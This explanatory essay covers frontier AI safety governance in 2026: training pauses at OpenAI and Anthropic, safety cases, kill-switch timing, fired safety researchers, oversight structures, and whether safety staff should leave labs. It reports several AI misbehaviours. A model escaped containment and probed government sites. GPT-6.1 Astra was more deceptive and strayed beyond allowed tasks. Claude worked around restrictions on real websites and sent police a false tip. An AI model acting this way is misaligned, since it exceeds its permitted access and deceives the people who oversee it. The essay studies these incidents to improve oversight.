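The September incident tested these arrangements. If the new rule covered the run, staff should have stopped it within about an hour of detection, but it continued for about two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay.

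OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but at first it stopped only the affected run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the wider halt came hours after the company disclosed other incidents on September 25. The full halt may therefore have lasted only about six days. Even counting from September 20, the August and September pauses add up to less than a month. Hobbhahn's imaginary company, which would accept at most three months' delay for safety, could also have paused for that long.

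The incident also showed how a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to operate, can be useful. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its case assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the assumption about internet access was false. Because OpenAI had written that assumption down, staff could see that the argument for continuing had failed, much as planners use signposts in Assumption-Based Planning to see when an assumption is failing.

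In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doesn't claim that its own are as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. But it thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

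OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the arrangements after the pause. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher is running. That doesn't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide to give the order, which could be much longer if stopping would ruin an expensive run.

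OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Saachi Jain, a safety chief at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. This is good evidence that internal tests can block a product. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost only weeks. Holding back a model for a year with no replacement would be a much harder test. Jasper Jackson, writing in the newsletter Transformer, thought scrapping the model looked like a good decision but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it.

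### Anthropic's turn

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two months later, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it explained that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

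Anthropic called the effects minimal and responded broadly by suspending access for every evaluation. But a company can act within days only if its monitoring works, and Anthropic had been slow to notice. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

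### Three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

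The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs to protect secrets, especially if a leak could help someone steal a model. But staff who don't know which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired will probably say less. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators, agreed with the evaluators in advance, would reduce this risk with almost no downside.

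### Structures meant to outlast their founders

Several structures are supposed to keep a company's safety rules working after its founders leave:

| Structure | What it can stop this year | What would help it survive new owners |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly, but it can choose directors and request outside reviews | Terms that shareholders can't change alone |
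| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The release of a model | Agreements with state governments |
| Outside evaluators | Nothing directly, but they can warn people | A legal right of access |
| Laws that enforce published frameworks | Breaches of a company's own promises, through fines | A minimum standard that companies can't rewrite |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors, eventually a majority of them. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk others are already causing, both the trust and the board must approve the report.

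The trustees could influence a release this year, but mainly through the directors they choose. Their long-term position depends on shareholders. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That limits the damage bad trustees could do, but it also gives new owners a way to weaken good ones. This risk has become more urgent since Anthropic filed for a public share sale. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the sale in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

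OpenAI's structure gives a safety body more direct power. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its board has a Safety and Security Committee. Under 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, this committee can halt a release even if the company's own framework would allow it. New owners would have to deal with two state governments before removing that power, so it should last longer than an ordinary company policy. But the power doesn't cover models that OpenAI uses only internally.

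A board can also fail to enforce a decision that it has the legal right to make. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A safety committee that wanted to stop a valuable release would need support from employees, many of whom own shares, as well as legal authority.

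Outside evaluators know more than most regulators but have less power than either company's board. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could notice a dangerous model before its release and warn the public. But Anthropic can redact their evidence, as it did METR's, and a new chief executive could end the arrangement because it is voluntary. Amodei wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, which would prevent a new chief executive from ending the arrangement and could also limit redactions.

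Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and these laws apply regardless of who owns the company. However, the promises a company advertises may not be the ones a court would enforce. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law, and it covers internally used models only in some cases. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A legislature could require companies to include certain safeguards in the legal document and to give 90 days' notice before weakening any of them. This would have prevented Anthropic from changing its security standard eight days before applying it.

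OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want rules that would also bind their competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on a policy that covers the speed of AI development as well as individual models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal that developers prove their safeguards work before crossing each of a series of shared thresholds. OpenAI did not specify where the thresholds would be or how a company would pass, so it is too early to tell whether the proposal would ever stop a developer. In September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

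### Should safety researchers leave?

The researchers who run a company's safety tests also make it easier for the company to sell its models. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible, urged them to quit. *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026) argues that company safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio doesn't expect enough regulation in time either, and he wants researchers to join groups such as his non-profit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design and has just received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

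Bengio accepts that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and described an atmosphere "of almost resignation". According to Coxon, colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and focused on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought events might get out of control. People who think this way will rarely use whatever influence their position gives them.

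Amodei's essay gives the main argument for staying. He thinks the danger depends heavily on how people build AI, and that a careful company can lead others to follow its example in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

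There is some evidence that one company's safety practices can spread to others. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and those frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. But they also worry that companies will copy Anthropic when it loosens its policy, which could lead companies to compete by weakening their safety policies. Amodei and Bengio both have an interest in the outcome, because Amodei needs to recruit safety researchers and Bengio is competing for them.

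Whether safety staff should stay at a company or join an outside group depends partly on their job. Someone who can stop a training run, or whose tests might block a release, is hard to replace if transformative AI arrives by 2028. Someone whose work mainly makes products more reliable gives up less by leaving. Outside groups are also much smaller, so each new person can make a bigger difference. If ten people left a company team of 200 for an evaluator with a staff of 40, the company's team would shrink by 5% and the evaluator would grow by 25%.

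In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton writes that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He left Anthropic for METR, where an evaluator can keep some of an insider's access without depending on the company for a salary.
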